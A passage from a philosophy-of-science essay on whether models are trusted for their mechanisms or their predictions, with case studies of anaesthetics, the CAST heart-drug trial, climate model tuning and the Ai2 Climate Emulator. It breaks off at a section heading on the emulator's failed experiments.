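Several philosophers object that what Craver considers a gap in the model is a strength. Arnon Levy argues that the model explains the whole cell's behaviour as the combined result of a vast number of small molecular events. The impulse depends on how much sodium and potassium the membrane as a whole lets through at each moment. Any population of gates that opened and closed at the same rates would produce the same impulse, so describing their molecular structure would add nothing to the explanation.

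Robert Batterman and Collin Rice go further and argue that some models explain a real system despite barely resembling it. In one of their examples, imaginary particles hop between the points of a grid and bounce off one another. On a large scale, these particles flow as real fluids do, although no real fluid is like this. In their view, the flow is explained by showing that many kinds of fluid behave alike if they share a few general features, such as the conservation of momentum, and that their other details make no difference.

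Two further arguments come from neuroscience. In a calculation called normalisation, a neuron's response is divided by the combined activity of its neighbours. Neuroscientists find it in several brain areas and species, where different cellular machinery may carry it out. Mazviita Chirimuuta argues that it is widespread because it is an efficient way to process information. Lauren Ross's argument concerns neurons that begin firing at very low rates as the current into them increases. Their ion channels differ, but mathematicians can reduce detailed models of many such neurons to one simple model. Ross holds that this reduction explains why the neurons behave alike.

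Craver and Kaplan replied in 2020 that they had never claimed that more detail makes an explanation better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that they judge completeness against the mechanism itself, which contains all and only the parts, activities and organisation relevant to the behaviour. A model that leaves out some of these can still explain the behaviour, since otherwise nobody would ever have explained anything. According to the encyclopedia's *Notes to Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*, Craver also accepts that an ideally complete explanation would often be very unwieldy and that scientists have legitimate practical reasons to omit details.

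This reply narrows the dispute a good deal. Craver and Kaplan can agree with Levy that the structure of a channel is irrelevant to the shape of the impulse, given the rates at which the channels open and close. They can add that the structure is relevant to why the channels have those rates. The reply works less well against Batterman and Rice, who want to know why so many different fluids flow alike. A full account of the molecules in one fluid would not answer that, even if it contained only relevant facts.

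Gervais (2015), in *Mechanistic and non-mechanistic varieties of dynamical models in cognitive science*, defends models that describe no mechanism at all. He concedes that accurate prediction, support for what-if claims and the unification of many phenomena do not show that such a model does more than describe. He argues that some of them also give understanding, and his example is a model of anticipation by the physicist Henning Voss. One system, x, changes by some rule f. A second system, y, follows the same rule with a correction:

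dx/dt = f(x)

dy/dt = f(y) + k[x(t) − y(t − τ)]

The correction compares the present state of x with the state y was in a short time τ ago. It is zero when the two are equal, so if y settles into that pattern, it stays ahead of x by τ. The equations help us understand how one thing could anticipate another without making a forecast, whatever the two are made of. Determining whether a person tapping along to a rhythm anticipates the beat in this way requires evidence about the person.

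Michael Strevens offers a way to tell when an explanation may leave something out. In his 2008 book *Depth*, he starts with a full causal description that implies the event and makes it as abstract as possible while it still implies the event. The details that remain are the ones that made a difference to the event. In the sealed box, this procedure would remove the exact resistance, because any value within a certain range would make the lamp bright, but it would keep the fact that current reached the filament. Strevens also allows black boxes, which specify what a component does but not how. A scientist may use one when the question takes the component's behaviour for granted, as an economist does with the psychology of shoppers. The explanation is then complete relative to that question, but describing how the component works would deepen it if those details made a difference to the outcome.

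These defences of omission are of limited help to someone with an opaque system. Ross's mathematicians begin with detailed models of particular neurons and show that the differences between them do not matter. Strevens removes details from a description that already contains them. The operator of the sealed box has no such description, so cannot tell whether the omitted wiring is irrelevant to the lamp or will soon make the rule fail. Levy's argument comes closest to helping, since Hodgkin and Huxley did not know about channels. But they had measured the permeabilities, which lie between the stimulus and the impulse, while the operator has measured nothing between the dial and the lamp.

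### Anaesthetics

Someone who relies on a rule may care more about where it stops holding than about why it holds. General anaesthetics suggest that people can use an effect very successfully without knowing its mechanism. William Morton publicly demonstrated surgery under ether in Boston in 1846, and surgeons adopted ether within months. They could predict that a patient who breathed enough of it would feel nothing, but for more than a century nobody had a sound account of how it worked. Researchers now know many of the proteins that anaesthetics act on, but still debate how these effects together produce unconsciousness.

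The first influential theory of anaesthesia made good predictions but had the wrong mechanism. Around 1900, Hans Meyer and Ernest Overton independently found that the more readily a substance dissolves in olive oil, the smaller the dose needed to anaesthetise an animal. The rule held across substances of very different strengths, and it suggested that anaesthetics work by dissolving in the fatty membranes of nerve cells. But although alcohols dissolve more readily in oil as their molecules get longer, they stop working as anaesthetics beyond a certain length. In 1984 Nicholas Franks and William Lieb showed that anaesthetics inhibit a firefly protein that contains no fat, at about the concentrations that anaesthetise animals. If anaesthetics work by fitting into pockets in proteins, molecules too long for the pocket should fail.

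Practical experience with anaesthetics also left doctors unaware of a rare danger that no average success rate would reveal. In 1960, two Melbourne doctors, Michael Denborough and Roger Lovell, described a young man with a broken leg who feared the anaesthetic more than the injury, because ten of his relatives had died after being given one. His family had a rare inherited condition, now called malignant hyperthermia, in which certain anaesthetics make muscle cells release calcium uncontrollably and the body overheats. The family had noticed the pattern without knowing the mechanism. Knowing the mechanism later allowed doctors to test people with no such family history, and to explain why dantrolene, which limits calcium release, can save patients who have the reaction.

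### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

Unlike the anaesthetists, who had a treatment that worked but no mechanism to explain it, cardiologists in the 1980s had a mechanism but lacked evidence that their treatment saved lives. Patients who have frequent premature heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly than other survivors. A premature beat can also trigger ventricular fibrillation, in which the heart quivers and stops pumping. Many doctors therefore prescribed drugs that suppress premature beats, expecting them to prevent deaths.

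The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, which began in the United States in 1987, tested this reasoning under favourable conditions. The investigators recruited patients who had survived a heart attack and had frequent premature heartbeats with few or no symptoms. They first gave each patient one or more of three drugs (encainide, flecainide and moricizine) to find one that suppressed the premature beats. The main trial included only patients for whom they found such a drug. The investigators randomly assigned each of these patients to that drug or a placebo, and neither the patients nor their doctors knew which it was.

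The investigators stopped the encainide and flecainide part of the trial in 1989 because too many patients on the drugs were dying. Debra Echt and colleagues published the final counts in 1991, after an average follow-up of ten months:

| | Encainide or flecainide | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 755 | 743 |
| Deaths from arrhythmia | 43 | 16 |
| Deaths from other heart conditions | 17 | 5 |
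| Deaths from other causes | 3 | 5 |
| All deaths | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |

The drugs more than doubled the death rate in patients whose premature beats they had already been shown to suppress, so failure to suppress the beats cannot easily explain the result. A second trial of moricizine also ended early, after an excess of deaths in the first two weeks of treatment.

The cardiologists had assumed that the drugs reduce premature beats and that fewer premature beats mean fewer deaths. The first assumption was correct. Their evidence for the second was mostly observational, and a badly scarred heart could cause both the beats and the deaths, as a drop in air pressure causes both the barometer's fall and the storm. The drugs also affected the risk of death in another way. They block sodium channels in the heart, which slows the electrical signal, and in damaged muscle a slow signal can circle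 back and set off the tissue again. This became the usual explanation of the deaths only after the trial.

Supporters of evidence-based medicine, the movement to base treatment on rigorous comparisons between groups of patients, often cite this trial as a warning against reasoning from mechanisms. A mechanist can answer that the cardiologists had only a "how-possibly" account and mistook it for the real one. That is right, but it would not have helped a doctor in 1987, who had no way of knowing that the account left out an important causal route. The trial does not support every form of functional grounding either. Anyone who tested the drugs by counting premature beats would have found the predicted effect in patient after patient. A randomised comparison of survival, the outcome that mattered, exposed the mistake.

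### Does a causal claim need evidence of a mechanism?

Federica Russo and Jon Williamson proposed in 2007 that causal claims in medicine typically need both evidence that the supposed cause makes a difference to the effect and evidence of how it produces that effect. Philosophers call this the Russo–Williamson thesis. By this standard, doctors should have been cautious about the heart drugs, because they had a mechanism but no good evidence that the drugs affected deaths.

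The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates both kinds of evidence with Paul Thagard's study of how doctors came to accept that the bacterium *Helicobacter pylori* causes stomach ulcers. Statistics linked the bacterium to ulcers, but bacteria seemed unlikely to survive in the stomach's acid. The case became stronger when researchers could explain how *H. pylori* survives there, by producing ammonia that neutralises the acid around it.

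In 2001 the Christmas issue of the *BMJ*, which is known for its light-hearted research, published Leonard Leibovici's randomised trial of prayer for patients who had been in hospital four to ten years earlier. He randomly divided the records of 3,393 patients with bloodstream infections into two groups and had someone pray for one of them. The patients in that group had had shorter fevers and hospital stays, and both differences were statistically significant. Almost nobody concludes that the prayer worked, and the obvious reason is that no known mechanism could carry an effect into the past.

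Critics reply that strong enough evidence that something makes a difference can establish it as a cause by itself. The philosopher Jeremy Howick defends this view. For example, nobody needed to know about proteins to be sure that ether caused unconsciousness. A more disputed example is Ignaz Semmelweis's work in Vienna. In the maternity ward where medical students trained, 11.4 per cent of mothers died of childbed fever in 1846. Semmelweis made doctors and students wash their hands in a chlorine solution from May 1847, and in 1848 the figure was 1.3 per cent. Many of his colleagues remained unconvinced, partly because his explanation, that they were carrying particles from corpses, did not fit the medical theories of the time. Defenders of the thesis can say that it correctly describes how those doctors judged the claim. But the thesis is also meant as a standard for how people ought to judge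 such claims, and in this case patients died because doctors demanded an acceptable mechanism.

Whether ether is a counterexample to the thesis depends on what counts as evidence of a mechanism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, later writers distinguish the method that produced the evidence from what it is evidence of. If the thesis requires laboratory work on the parts and steps, ether is a counterexample. If it requires only some reason to think that a mechanism exists, a large and careful trial may provide that reason, because once chance and bias are unlikely, something must connect the drug to the recovery. The thesis is then compatible with ether, but it requires little beyond the trial. A more defensible version is that what we know about mechanisms should affect how much statistical evidence we demand. Ether needed little such evidence, whereas the claim that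 prayer changes the past would need far more than one trial.

The practical dispute is about how to rank evidence. Evidence-based medicine usually places randomised trials, and reviews that combine them, well above evidence about mechanisms. Defenders of the Russo–Williamson thesis want to treat the two kinds of evidence as equals with different weaknesses. The usual ranking seems right for judging whether a drug helped the people in a trial, and the deaths from encainide and flecainide are the best argument for it. It is less convincing for predicting whether the drug will help people outside the trial.

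### Carrying a result to new patients

A trial shows what a treatment did to the people who took part. To expect the same effect in another population, we have to assume that the two groups are alike in the ways that matter. Daniel Steel calls the difficulty with justifying this assumption the extrapolator's circle. To know that the groups are similar enough, we seem to need to know already how the treatment works in the new population, which is what we wanted to learn by studying the first.

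Steel's solution, summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is to compare the mechanisms only at the stages where they are likely to differ. One of his cases is whether rats or mice are the better guide to how aflatoxin affects humans. Aflatoxin is a poison from mould that causes liver cancer in rats but hardly any in mice. In all three species the liver turns it into a substance that damages DNA. Mice have an enzyme that disposes of this substance very efficiently, while humans and rats are much worse at disposing of it. The rat is therefore the better guide, and researchers can establish this without causing cancer in people.

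The same idea can turn a trial result into a numerical prediction. Suppose a drug is inert until a liver enzyme converts it. Among people with a working enzyme, 60 per cent recover with the drug and 20 per cent without it. Among people who lack the enzyme, 20 per cent recover either way. If 90 per cent of the patients in the trial have the enzyme, the drug will raise the recovery rate by

0.9 × 40 + 0.1 × 0 = 36 percentage points

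In a country where only half the patients have it, the expected gain is

0.5 × 40 + 0.5 × 0 = 20 percentage points

Researchers who know the mechanism know to measure the enzyme in the new country. The blood-thinning drug clopidogrel depends on a liver enzyme in this way, and the share of people whose version of the enzyme works poorly differs between populations.

The calculation assumes that people with the same enzyme respond alike in both countries, and knowing the mechanism does not guarantee that. Howick and colleagues object that knowledge of mechanisms is usually incomplete, so a comparison of the known stages may miss the one that differs. Cardiologists who compared two patients' premature beats would have overlooked the scarred muscle where the drugs did their harm. A statistician might also discover the enzyme's role without any biochemistry, by noticing that one group of patients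 in the trial did not respond.

But that method depends on having such a group. If everyone in the trial had a working enzyme, the records would contain no sign that the enzyme mattered, however many patients took part, just as data can't separate the effects of two inputs that always moved together. A chemist who knew that the drug is inert until the liver converts it could still warn doctors in the second country before any of their patients took it.

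## Are climate models grounded by their predictions or by their physics?

Climate scientists, like the chemist who warned doctors about patients nobody had treated yet, want to predict something they have not observed, in their case the effects of carbon dioxide levels that have not occurred since people began to measure temperature. Successful predictions give them some reason to trust their models, but mostly concern a world that had warmed by about a degree. For larger changes, they also rely on knowing how air, water and radiation behave. Chacón Sartori's comparison leaves out this knowledge, because it classes climate models as grounded on the basis that their predictions track outcomes.

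### How modellers build a climate model

A global climate model divides the atmosphere and oceans into a grid of boxes and uses conservation laws to calculate how the contents of each box change. For example, if more air flows into a box than out of it, the mass of air in the box must rise by the difference. The model tracks energy, momentum and water in the same way. A computer calculates the flows between neighbouring boxes, updates every box, advances the simulated time by a few minutes and repeats the process. In *The Art and Science of Climate Model Tuning*, Hourdin, Mauritsen and colleagues (2017) call this part of a model its dynamical core and give the typical width of a box as 25 to 300 kilometres.

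A fair-weather cloud may be only a kilometre across, too small for modellers to calculate its motion on such a coarse grid. They still have to account for it, because clouds reflect sunlight and trap heat. To do this they use a parameterisation, a formula that estimates the combined effect of small-scale processes from the average conditions in the grid box. A simple one uses humidity and temperature to estimate how much of the box cloud covers. A more elaborate one represents a plume of warm, moist air rising from the surface and mixing with the surrounding air. These formulas contain numbers, such as the rate of mixing, that theory and observation often leave uncertain.

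Tuning means choosing parameter values so that the whole model's output resembles selected observations. The usual target is the balance between the energy the Earth receives from the Sun and the energy it loses. Clouds cool the planet by about 20 watts per square metre, give or take several watts, yet a change of one watt per square metre in the balance typically shifts a model's average surface temperature by 0.5 to 1.5 °C. Without tuning, a model would drift towards a climate unlike the real one. When Hourdin and colleagues surveyed 23 modelling centres in 2014, 22 reported adjusting parameters to get properties such as this balance right.

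The centres disagreed about whether to tune their models to match twentieth-century warming as well. About 35 per cent rated it very important or decisive, while 30 per cent would not consider it at all. If modellers adjust a model until it reproduces past warming, the match is poor evidence that the model is right. Even staff at a centre that avoids explicit tuning know the observed warming in advance, and they may stop changing a sensitive parameter once the match looks good.

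### How two errors can cancel

The Geophysical Fluid Dynamics Laboratory, an American government laboratory in Princeton, built a climate model called CM3 in which cloud droplets must reach a threshold radius before they start turning into rain. The threshold affects how much past warming the model simulates, because air pollution changes the size of cloud droplets. Aerosols such as smoke and sulphate particles give water vapour more surfaces to condense on, so the same amount of water forms more and smaller droplets. Clouds made of small droplets reflect more sunlight. If the threshold is high, these droplets also take longer to become rain, so the clouds last longer and cool the planet more.

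Golaz, Horowitz and Levy (2013), in *Cloud tuning in a coupled climate model*, built two alternative versions of CM3. They changed the threshold along with other uncertain cloud parameters, so that each version still had the observed energy balance.

| | Threshold radius (micrometres) | Warming over the twentieth century (°C) |
|---|---|---|
| CM3w | 6.0 | 0.57 |
| CM3 | 8.2 | 0.22 |
| CM3c | 10.6 | about 0 |
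| Real world | about 10 | 0.53–0.59 |

The three versions simulated almost the same climate for 1981–2000, so comparing them with present-day averages would not have revealed that they differed on whether the planet had warmed at all. CM3w best matches the temperature record. But Suzuki, Golaz and colleagues (2014), in *Evaluating cloud parameterizations in a climate model with satellite observations*, compared different thresholds with satellite data on how warm clouds begin to rain, and the data contradicted the threshold that gave the best temperature trend. They inferred that the model contains compensating errors. With realistic droplets it warms too little, so something else must be wrong, and the unrealistically small threshold hides that error.

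Compensating errors are dangerous because they may stop cancelling. Hourdin and colleagues give an approximate formula for warming under a gradually increasing forcing:

T ≈ F / (κ − λ)

The forcing F is the change that greenhouse gases, aerosols and other drivers impose on the Earth's energy balance. The number κ measures how efficiently the deep ocean takes up heat. The feedback parameter λ is negative, and it is closer to zero in a model with a higher climate sensitivity, which is the warming that eventually follows a doubling of carbon dioxide. Suppose that greenhouse gases contribute 3.0 watts per square metre in two models. Model A has weak aerosol cooling and a low sensitivity, while Model B has strong aerosol cooling and a high sensitivity:

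Model A: (3.0 − 1.3) / 2.0 = 0.85 °C

Model B: (3.0 − 1.9) / 1.3 = 0.85 °C

Now suppose that the greenhouse forcing doubles and clean-air laws remove the aerosols:

Model A: 6.0 / 2.0 = 3.0 °C

Model B: 6.0 / 1.3 = 4.6 °C

If Model A is right, Model B has two errors that cancel exactly in the past but make its projection of the future 1.6 °C too warm.

In 2007 the climate scientist Jeffrey Kiehl compared eleven models that all reproduced twentieth-century warming well. Their aerosol forcings differed by as much as a factor of three and their climate sensitivities by a factor of two, and the more sensitive models tended to have weaker total forcing. This pattern was less clear in the next generation of models.

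The timing of the warming can expose some of these compensations. When the Max Planck Institute for Meteorology corrected programming errors in its climate model, the model's sensitivity doubled to about 7 °C (Mauritsen and Roeckner, 2020, *Tuning the MPI‐ESM1.2 Global Climate Model to Improve the Match With Instrumental*). The modellers lowered it to about 3 °C, mainly by making shallow clouds mix faster with the surrounding air. They also used a much simpler model to test the effect of keeping the sensitivity at 7 °C and more than doubling the aerosol cooling. The total warming came out about right, but the years from the 1960s to the early 2000s were too cold. Aerosol cooling had grown until the 1970s and then changed little, while greenhouse gases kept increasing, so the extra aerosol cooling could not offset the high sensitivity in every decade.

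### How good were past projections?

The best test of a climate model is a projection published before the warming happened. In 2020, Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, in *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, compared 17 projections from 1970 to 2001 with observed temperatures up to 2017 at the latest. They called a projection consistent with the observations if the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference between the two included zero. Ten of the 17 met this standard, four had too much warming, and three had too little.

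A projection can fail even if the model's physics is perfect. As RealClimate (2019), a blog by climate scientists, points out, some early modellers assumed that carbon dioxide would reach 450 parts per million by 2020, well above the real figure. To allow for such mistakes, Hausfather and colleagues also compared the warming per unit of forcing, scaled to a doubling of carbon dioxide:

implied response = 3.7 × (change in temperature) / (change in forcing)

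where 3.7 watts per square metre is the forcing from a doubling. On this measure, 14 of the 17 projections were consistent with the observations. The study also gave each projection a skill score, on which 1 is perfect and a negative number is worse than forecasting no change:

| Projection | Skill for temperature over time | Skill for temperature against forcing |
|---|---|---|
| Mitchell, 1970 | 0.91 | 0.41 |
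| Rasool and Schneider, 1971 | 0.19 | 0.42 |
| Hansen and colleagues, 1988, Scenario B | 0.48 | 0.79 |
| Manabe and Stouffer, 1993 | 0.71 | 0.87 |

Scenario B, which James Hansen's group at NASA considered the most plausible of its three, overestimated the warming by about 54 per cent. Its forcing grew 27 per cent faster than the central estimate of the real forcing. Since 1.54 / 1.27 is about 1.21, the model still warmed about 21 per cent too much for its forcing. This discrepancy is within the uncertainties, but the wrong forcing accounts for only about half of the excess warming. The correction is uncertain, as RealClimate notes, because nobody knows the real forcing exactly and different forcings may have different effects per watt.

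The correction brought five projections into line but made one fail. J. Murray Mitchell's 1970 projection had the second-highest score for temperature over time, but its warming per unit of forcing was too high. Like several others from that decade, it assumed that the atmosphere adjusts to a forcing at once, when in fact the oceans delay the warming. It also left out every greenhouse gas except carbon dioxide, which made the forcing too small, and the two errors cancelled. If tracking outcomes were enough for grounding, Mitchell's projection would be one of the best grounded on the list.

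The IPCC's *Assessing past projections of global temperature change*, a figure in the 2021 report of the United Nations' climate panel, extended this comparison to 2020. In 2025 Torbjörn Törnqvist and colleagues checked the panel's sea-level projection from 1996. Its most likely outcome was a rise of almost 8 centimetres over 30 years, and the sea rose about 9. But the projection had underestimated the contribution of melting ice sheets by more than 2 centimetres, so it must have overestimated something else. Because these errors partly offset each other, comparing only the totals would not have revealed them.

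None of these comparisons tests the models in CMIP6, the sixth round of a project in which modelling centres run the same experiments. Ten of the first 27 CMIP6 models had climate sensitivities above 4.5 °C, whereas the IPCC judged in 2021 that the real value was likely between 2.5 and 4 °C. Several of the sensitive models warmed much faster than the real Earth from about 1980. Mauritsen and Roeckner cite evidence that the high values came from a change in how many centres represented clouds outside the tropics. As the climate warms, icy clouds turn to liquid, which reflects more sunlight and so slows the warming. This effect is weaker in a model whose clouds start with less ice. Some centres had reduced the ice because satellite observations showed that real clouds contained more liquid, so making one part of a model more realistic could make the whole model less accurate.

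CESM2, an American model with a sensitivity above 5 °C, reproduced the long-term warming of the twentieth century reasonably well. But when Jiang Zhu and colleagues used it to simulate the last ice age, it produced more than 11 °C of cooling, nearly twice as much as the geological evidence suggests. Its fit to a century of modest warming had not shown how it would behave under a larger change. For its 2021 report, the IPCC adjusted the models' projections of global temperature using observed warming and independent estimates of sensitivity, rather than simply averaging them. A model's sensitivity can also be too low. In 2025 Gunnar Myhre and colleagues reported that the models with the lowest sensitivities matched the satellite record of how quickly the Earth is accumulating heat poorly.

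### Has anyone intervened on the climate?

People changed the atmosphere on a vast scale over the past century, but this was a poor experiment by Woodward's conditions, which require that an intervention not be correlated with other causes of the outcome. Burning coal releases carbon dioxide, which warms the planet, and sulphur, which forms aerosols that cool it. For much of the twentieth century the two increased together, as X and Z did in the example of the rival laws. There is also no second Earth without emissions to serve as a control. And because the real climate has run only once, we can't repeat it to see how much the warming varies by chance, as the Hamburg modellers did when they ran one version of their model 100 times from different starting conditions.

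The philosopher Elisabeth Lloyd notes in her half of Lloyd and Parker's *Confirmation and Climate Models* (2009) that manipulation and experiment are generally impossible for the climate, although they are possible for climate models. Modellers routinely quadruple a model's carbon dioxide all at once and follow the result for 150 simulated years. This shows how the model responds to the intervention, but not how the Earth would respond. Chacón Sartori writes that climate models' predictions track outcomes "under intervention", but those predictions have hardly ever been tested against interventions on the real climate.

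The eruption of Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines in June 1991 provided the closest thing to such a test. It put millions of tonnes of sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere, where the gas formed a haze that reflected sunlight. In January 1992 Hansen's group published a forecast from its climate model that the planet would cool by about half a degree, that the cooling would peak late in 1992, and that record warmth would return later in the decade. Temperatures fell by roughly that amount, and 1998 became the warmest year yet measured. Because the forecast was published first, nobody could have tuned the model to this result.

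The eruption comes close to meeting Woodward's conditions. Nothing in the climate caused it, and it changed the amount of sunlight without much changing carbon dioxide levels. But it coincided with an El Niño, a natural warming of the tropical Pacific that raises global temperature, so scientists have to allow for that when they estimate the eruption's effect.

Pinatubo also provided evidence about a mediator, water vapour. Cold air holds less of this greenhouse gas, so an initial cooling should dry the atmosphere and cause further cooling. In 2002 Brian Soden and colleagues reported that satellites had detected this drying and that a climate model reproduced it. When they switched off the effect of water vapour in the model, it cooled less than the real atmosphere had. This tested whether the drying contributed to the cooling or was only another effect of the eruption. They could run the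 test only in the model, because in the real atmosphere they could observe water vapour but not hold it fixed.

But a volcanic eruption is a poor guide to a century of warming. Pinatubo's haze lasted about two years, too short for the deep ocean to respond much, and it dimmed sunlight instead of trapping heat. In 2005 Tom Wigley and colleagues estimated that the cooling after Pinatubo was compatible with any climate sensitivity from about 1.8 to 5.2 °C. The forecast was a success for functional grounding, but it couldn't have ruled out most of the CMIP6 models that were later judged too sensitive.

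### What does a good fit show?

In *Model Evaluation*, the philosopher Wendy Parker (2020) proposes that scientists ask whether a climate model is adequate for a particular purpose, given who will use it, how and in what circumstances. Parker argues that it is a mistake to ask whether observations confirm the model as a whole, because modellers know from the start that some of its assumptions are false. Some climate models, for example, represent the ocean as a motionless slab. Such a model would be inadequate for studying how ocean currents will change, however well it agreed with temperature records.

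On Parker's view, a model can be adequate even if it contains large errors, as long as they mostly cancel in the intended use. Mitchell's projection was adequate for estimating the warming from 1970 to 2000, but it would have been a bad choice for a century in which other greenhouse gases increased too. A user can also make the purpose more demanding by requiring a correct prediction that accounts for the main factors that determine the result. Parker's view therefore allows both standards of grounding, and the choice between them depends on what the model is for.

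It is hard to test whether a climate model is adequate for long-term projections. A wind-power company can check yesterday's forecast against yesterday's output. Climate modellers project what would happen under several emission scenarios, of which at most one will occur, and they cannot wait until 2100 to check the result. They have to test the model on other cases, such as the recent past or an ice age, and judge how similar those cases are to the future. To judge this, they need some account of what drives the climate in each case, so they face a version of what Steel calls the extrapolator's circle.

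Christoph Baumberger, Reto Knutti and Gertrude Hirsch Hadorn examined this inference in 2017. They considered three reasons for trusting a projection: the model fits observations, other models agree with it, and background knowledge (above all physics) supports its assumptions. They concluded that even all three together do not guarantee that a model is adequate for long-term projections, though the reasons do add up to a non-deductive argument that it is. Parker objects that the three researchers say little about how to weigh the reasons against one another. This matters for a model like CESM2, which matched the recent record well but the ice age badly.

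Lloyd is more optimistic about what fit can show, provided that the model fits a variety of variables. Simulating one variable accurately does not usually guarantee simulating another equally well, so each success adds new evidence. One of her examples is the height of the tropopause, the boundary between the lower atmosphere and the stratosphere. Models reproduced the observed change in this height, although modellers do not use it to develop or tune the models.

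Her other main example is the pattern of warming near the ground and cooling high in the atmosphere. A brighter Sun would have warmed the upper atmosphere too, whereas extra carbon dioxide should cool it. The pattern is therefore evidence about how the warming came about as well as how much there was, and it helps to separate causes that a single global temperature could not distinguish.

Kiehl's eleven models reached similar results from different assumptions about aerosols, which Lloyd takes as support for this optimism. She argues that if models with very different aerosols all need greenhouse gases to reproduce the warming, the role of greenhouse gases does not depend on getting the aerosols right. Her argument is convincing about whether greenhouse gases warm the planet, but much less convincing about how strongly, because the models' errors could cancel there. Agreement among models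 is also weaker evidence than it looks, because modelling centres share ideas, code and sometimes faults. Many models, for instance, wrongly produce a second band of heavy tropical rain in the Pacific, which tuning has not removed.

### Can modellers trace an error to one part?

Johannes Lenhard and Eric Winsberg argued in 2010 that modellers generally cannot trace a climate model's successes or failures to particular parts of it. A climate model has modules for the atmosphere, the oceans, the ice and so on, but they are hard to test one at a time because they affect one another throughout a simulation, and modellers tune them together and add patches to make them work together. Lenhard and Winsberg call this "fuzzy modularity". An error in the output could come from any module or from the way several of them interact, and a correct result can't be credited to any single module. Lenhard adds,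 in Gramelsberger, Lenhard and Parker's *Philosophical Perspectives on Earth System Modeling*, that choices in one part of a model come to depend on earlier choices elsewhere, so modellers may lose track of which assumption produces which result.

The argument holds for evidence from the model's overall output. All three versions of CM3 matched the present climate, and the one that best reproduced the observed warming used an unrealistic droplet threshold. But modellers can also test individual parts of a model. Suzuki and colleagues found the fault in the droplet threshold from observations of how real clouds start to rain. In Hamburg, modellers changed the rate at which shallow clouds mix with the surrounding air, reran the model and found that this rate strongly affected the model's climate sensitivity. Anyone with the code can change any part of a climate model in this way, which is not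 possible with the climate itself.

Neither case refutes Lenhard and Winsberg, however. The satellite data showed that the threshold in CM3 was unrealistic but did not reveal the other error it was masking. Mauritsen and Roeckner knew that faster mixing lowered the Hamburg model's sensitivity, but that does not prove that slow mixing had been the error or that the change made the model more like the atmosphere. They acknowledge that they did not constrain the individual feedbacks, which may therefore differ from independent estimates.

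Hourdin and colleagues explain that if earlier tuning has hidden several errors, correcting one of them can make the model's output worse, so modellers may hesitate to adopt the better formula. A centre that judged its model only by its output would have a reason to keep an incorrect treatment of droplets. Hourdin and colleagues therefore recommend testing individual processes as well as the overall climate.

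### Which parts are grounded, and how?

A climate model does not have a single kind of grounding, because the evidence for its parts differs so much.

| Part of the model or claim | Main evidence | Grounding |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon dioxide absorbs infrared radiation | Laboratory experiments, measurements in the atmosphere | Mechanistic and functional |
| Large-scale movement of air and water | Conservation laws, observed winds and currents | Mechanistic, down to the size of a box |
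| Cloud formulas | Physical theory, field measurements, satellites, tuning | Partly mechanistic |
| Numbers chosen only by tuning | Fit to the observed climate | Neither |
| Cooling in the years after a large eruption | Pinatubo | Functional |
| Amount of warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide | Recent warming, past climates, physics | Partly functional, partly mechanistic |

Much of the evidence for the first row comes from interventions. A physicist can put carbon dioxide in a tube, vary the amount and measure how much infrared radiation gets through. Daniel Feldman and colleagues measured the same step outdoors. They reported in 2015 that, as carbon dioxide rose by 22 parts per million between 2000 and 2010, the infrared radiation it sent down to two American sites increased by about 0.2 watts per square metre. That radiation is a mediator between the gas and the warming, and the operator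 of the sealed box had no such measurement.

Tuned numbers have the weakest support. Matching the present climate is a success in observational prediction, but the three versions of CM3 showed that it doesn't establish what would happen if the drivers changed. A number has better support when it can be measured independently, as the droplet threshold was with satellites. Some numbers have no direct counterpart to measure, such as the average mixing rate of an imaginary plume that represents many clouds.

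The physics in these models also rests on successful predictions, many of them about laboratory interventions, as a defender of functional grounding could point out. But those predictions concern the parts of the climate and the steps between them, and Chacón Sartori's thesis was about systems whose parts and steps nobody can check. As he says, nobody observes the atmosphere at every scale, but scientists observe it at many and know the laws that govern much of what happens in between. The atmosphere is therefore not a black box in the sense his argument requires, and climate models cannot serve as a precedent for trusting an explanation of a system whose inner steps nobody has examined. A climate model in which machine learning has replaced the physics would be a closer comparison.

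His description fits clouds better than the rest of the model. Modellers often have to choose between cloud formulas by how well the whole model performs, and different choices can pass the same tests. Clouds are also the main reason models disagree about how much the planet will warm when carbon dioxide doubles.

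## What happens when a learned model replaces the physics?

The Ai2 Climate Emulator (ACE), from the Allen Institute for AI, is much closer to a black box than an ordinary climate model is. A neural network replaces the equations for air, water and radiation, and nobody can identify a causal structure in its internal numbers. Early versions reproduced the climate of recent decades but responded absurdly when researchers changed only one input. In 2026 two groups published fixes. One ran new experiments on a physics-based model, and the other gave the network a part of the mechanism that physicists already understood.

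### How ACE works

ACE divides the globe into cells spanning one degree of latitude and longitude, and the air above each cell into eight layers. It starts from the state of the atmosphere at a given moment, including the temperature, water content and wind in every layer. The user also supplies conditions that ACE does not predict, such as incoming sunlight, sea surface temperature, sea ice extent and global carbon dioxide concentration. The network calculates the state of the atmosphere six hours later, and this output becomes the input for the next step, so a simulated year takes 1,460 steps. *Counterfactual Predictions in Scientific Emulators Without Controlled Experiments* (Yao, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) describes one version that carries 38 quantities per cell from step to step and calculates 12 more as by-products, including rainfall and the radiation that escapes to space.

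ACE learns to predict the next state from a recorded one, without being programmed with the laws of motion or the physics of radiation. During training, an algorithm adjusts the network's internal numbers to reduce the difference between its prediction and the record. The developers then train the latest version on chains of up to 20 steps, or five days. They also impose a few physical constraints through a correction after each step, which balances the budgets of dry air and water and rules out negative rainfall. The advantage of this approach is speed, since one graphics processor can simulate about 775 years of climate in a day.

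ACE's abilities depend heavily on the data it learned from. *Disentangling the effects of sea surface temperature and CO2* (Clark, Arcomano and colleagues, 2026) compares two earlier versions that both learned from SHiELD, a physics-based model from the Princeton laboratory that built CM3. ACE2-SHiELD learned from about 132 years of weather that SHiELD simulated using the observed sea temperatures, sea ice and carbon dioxide of recent decades. For ACE2-SOM, the developers connected SHiELD to a motionless "slab" ocean and let the climate settle at one, two and four times the 1997 concentration of carbon dioxide. A third version, ACE2-ERA5, learned from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a weather model.

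### Two experiments that ACE failed

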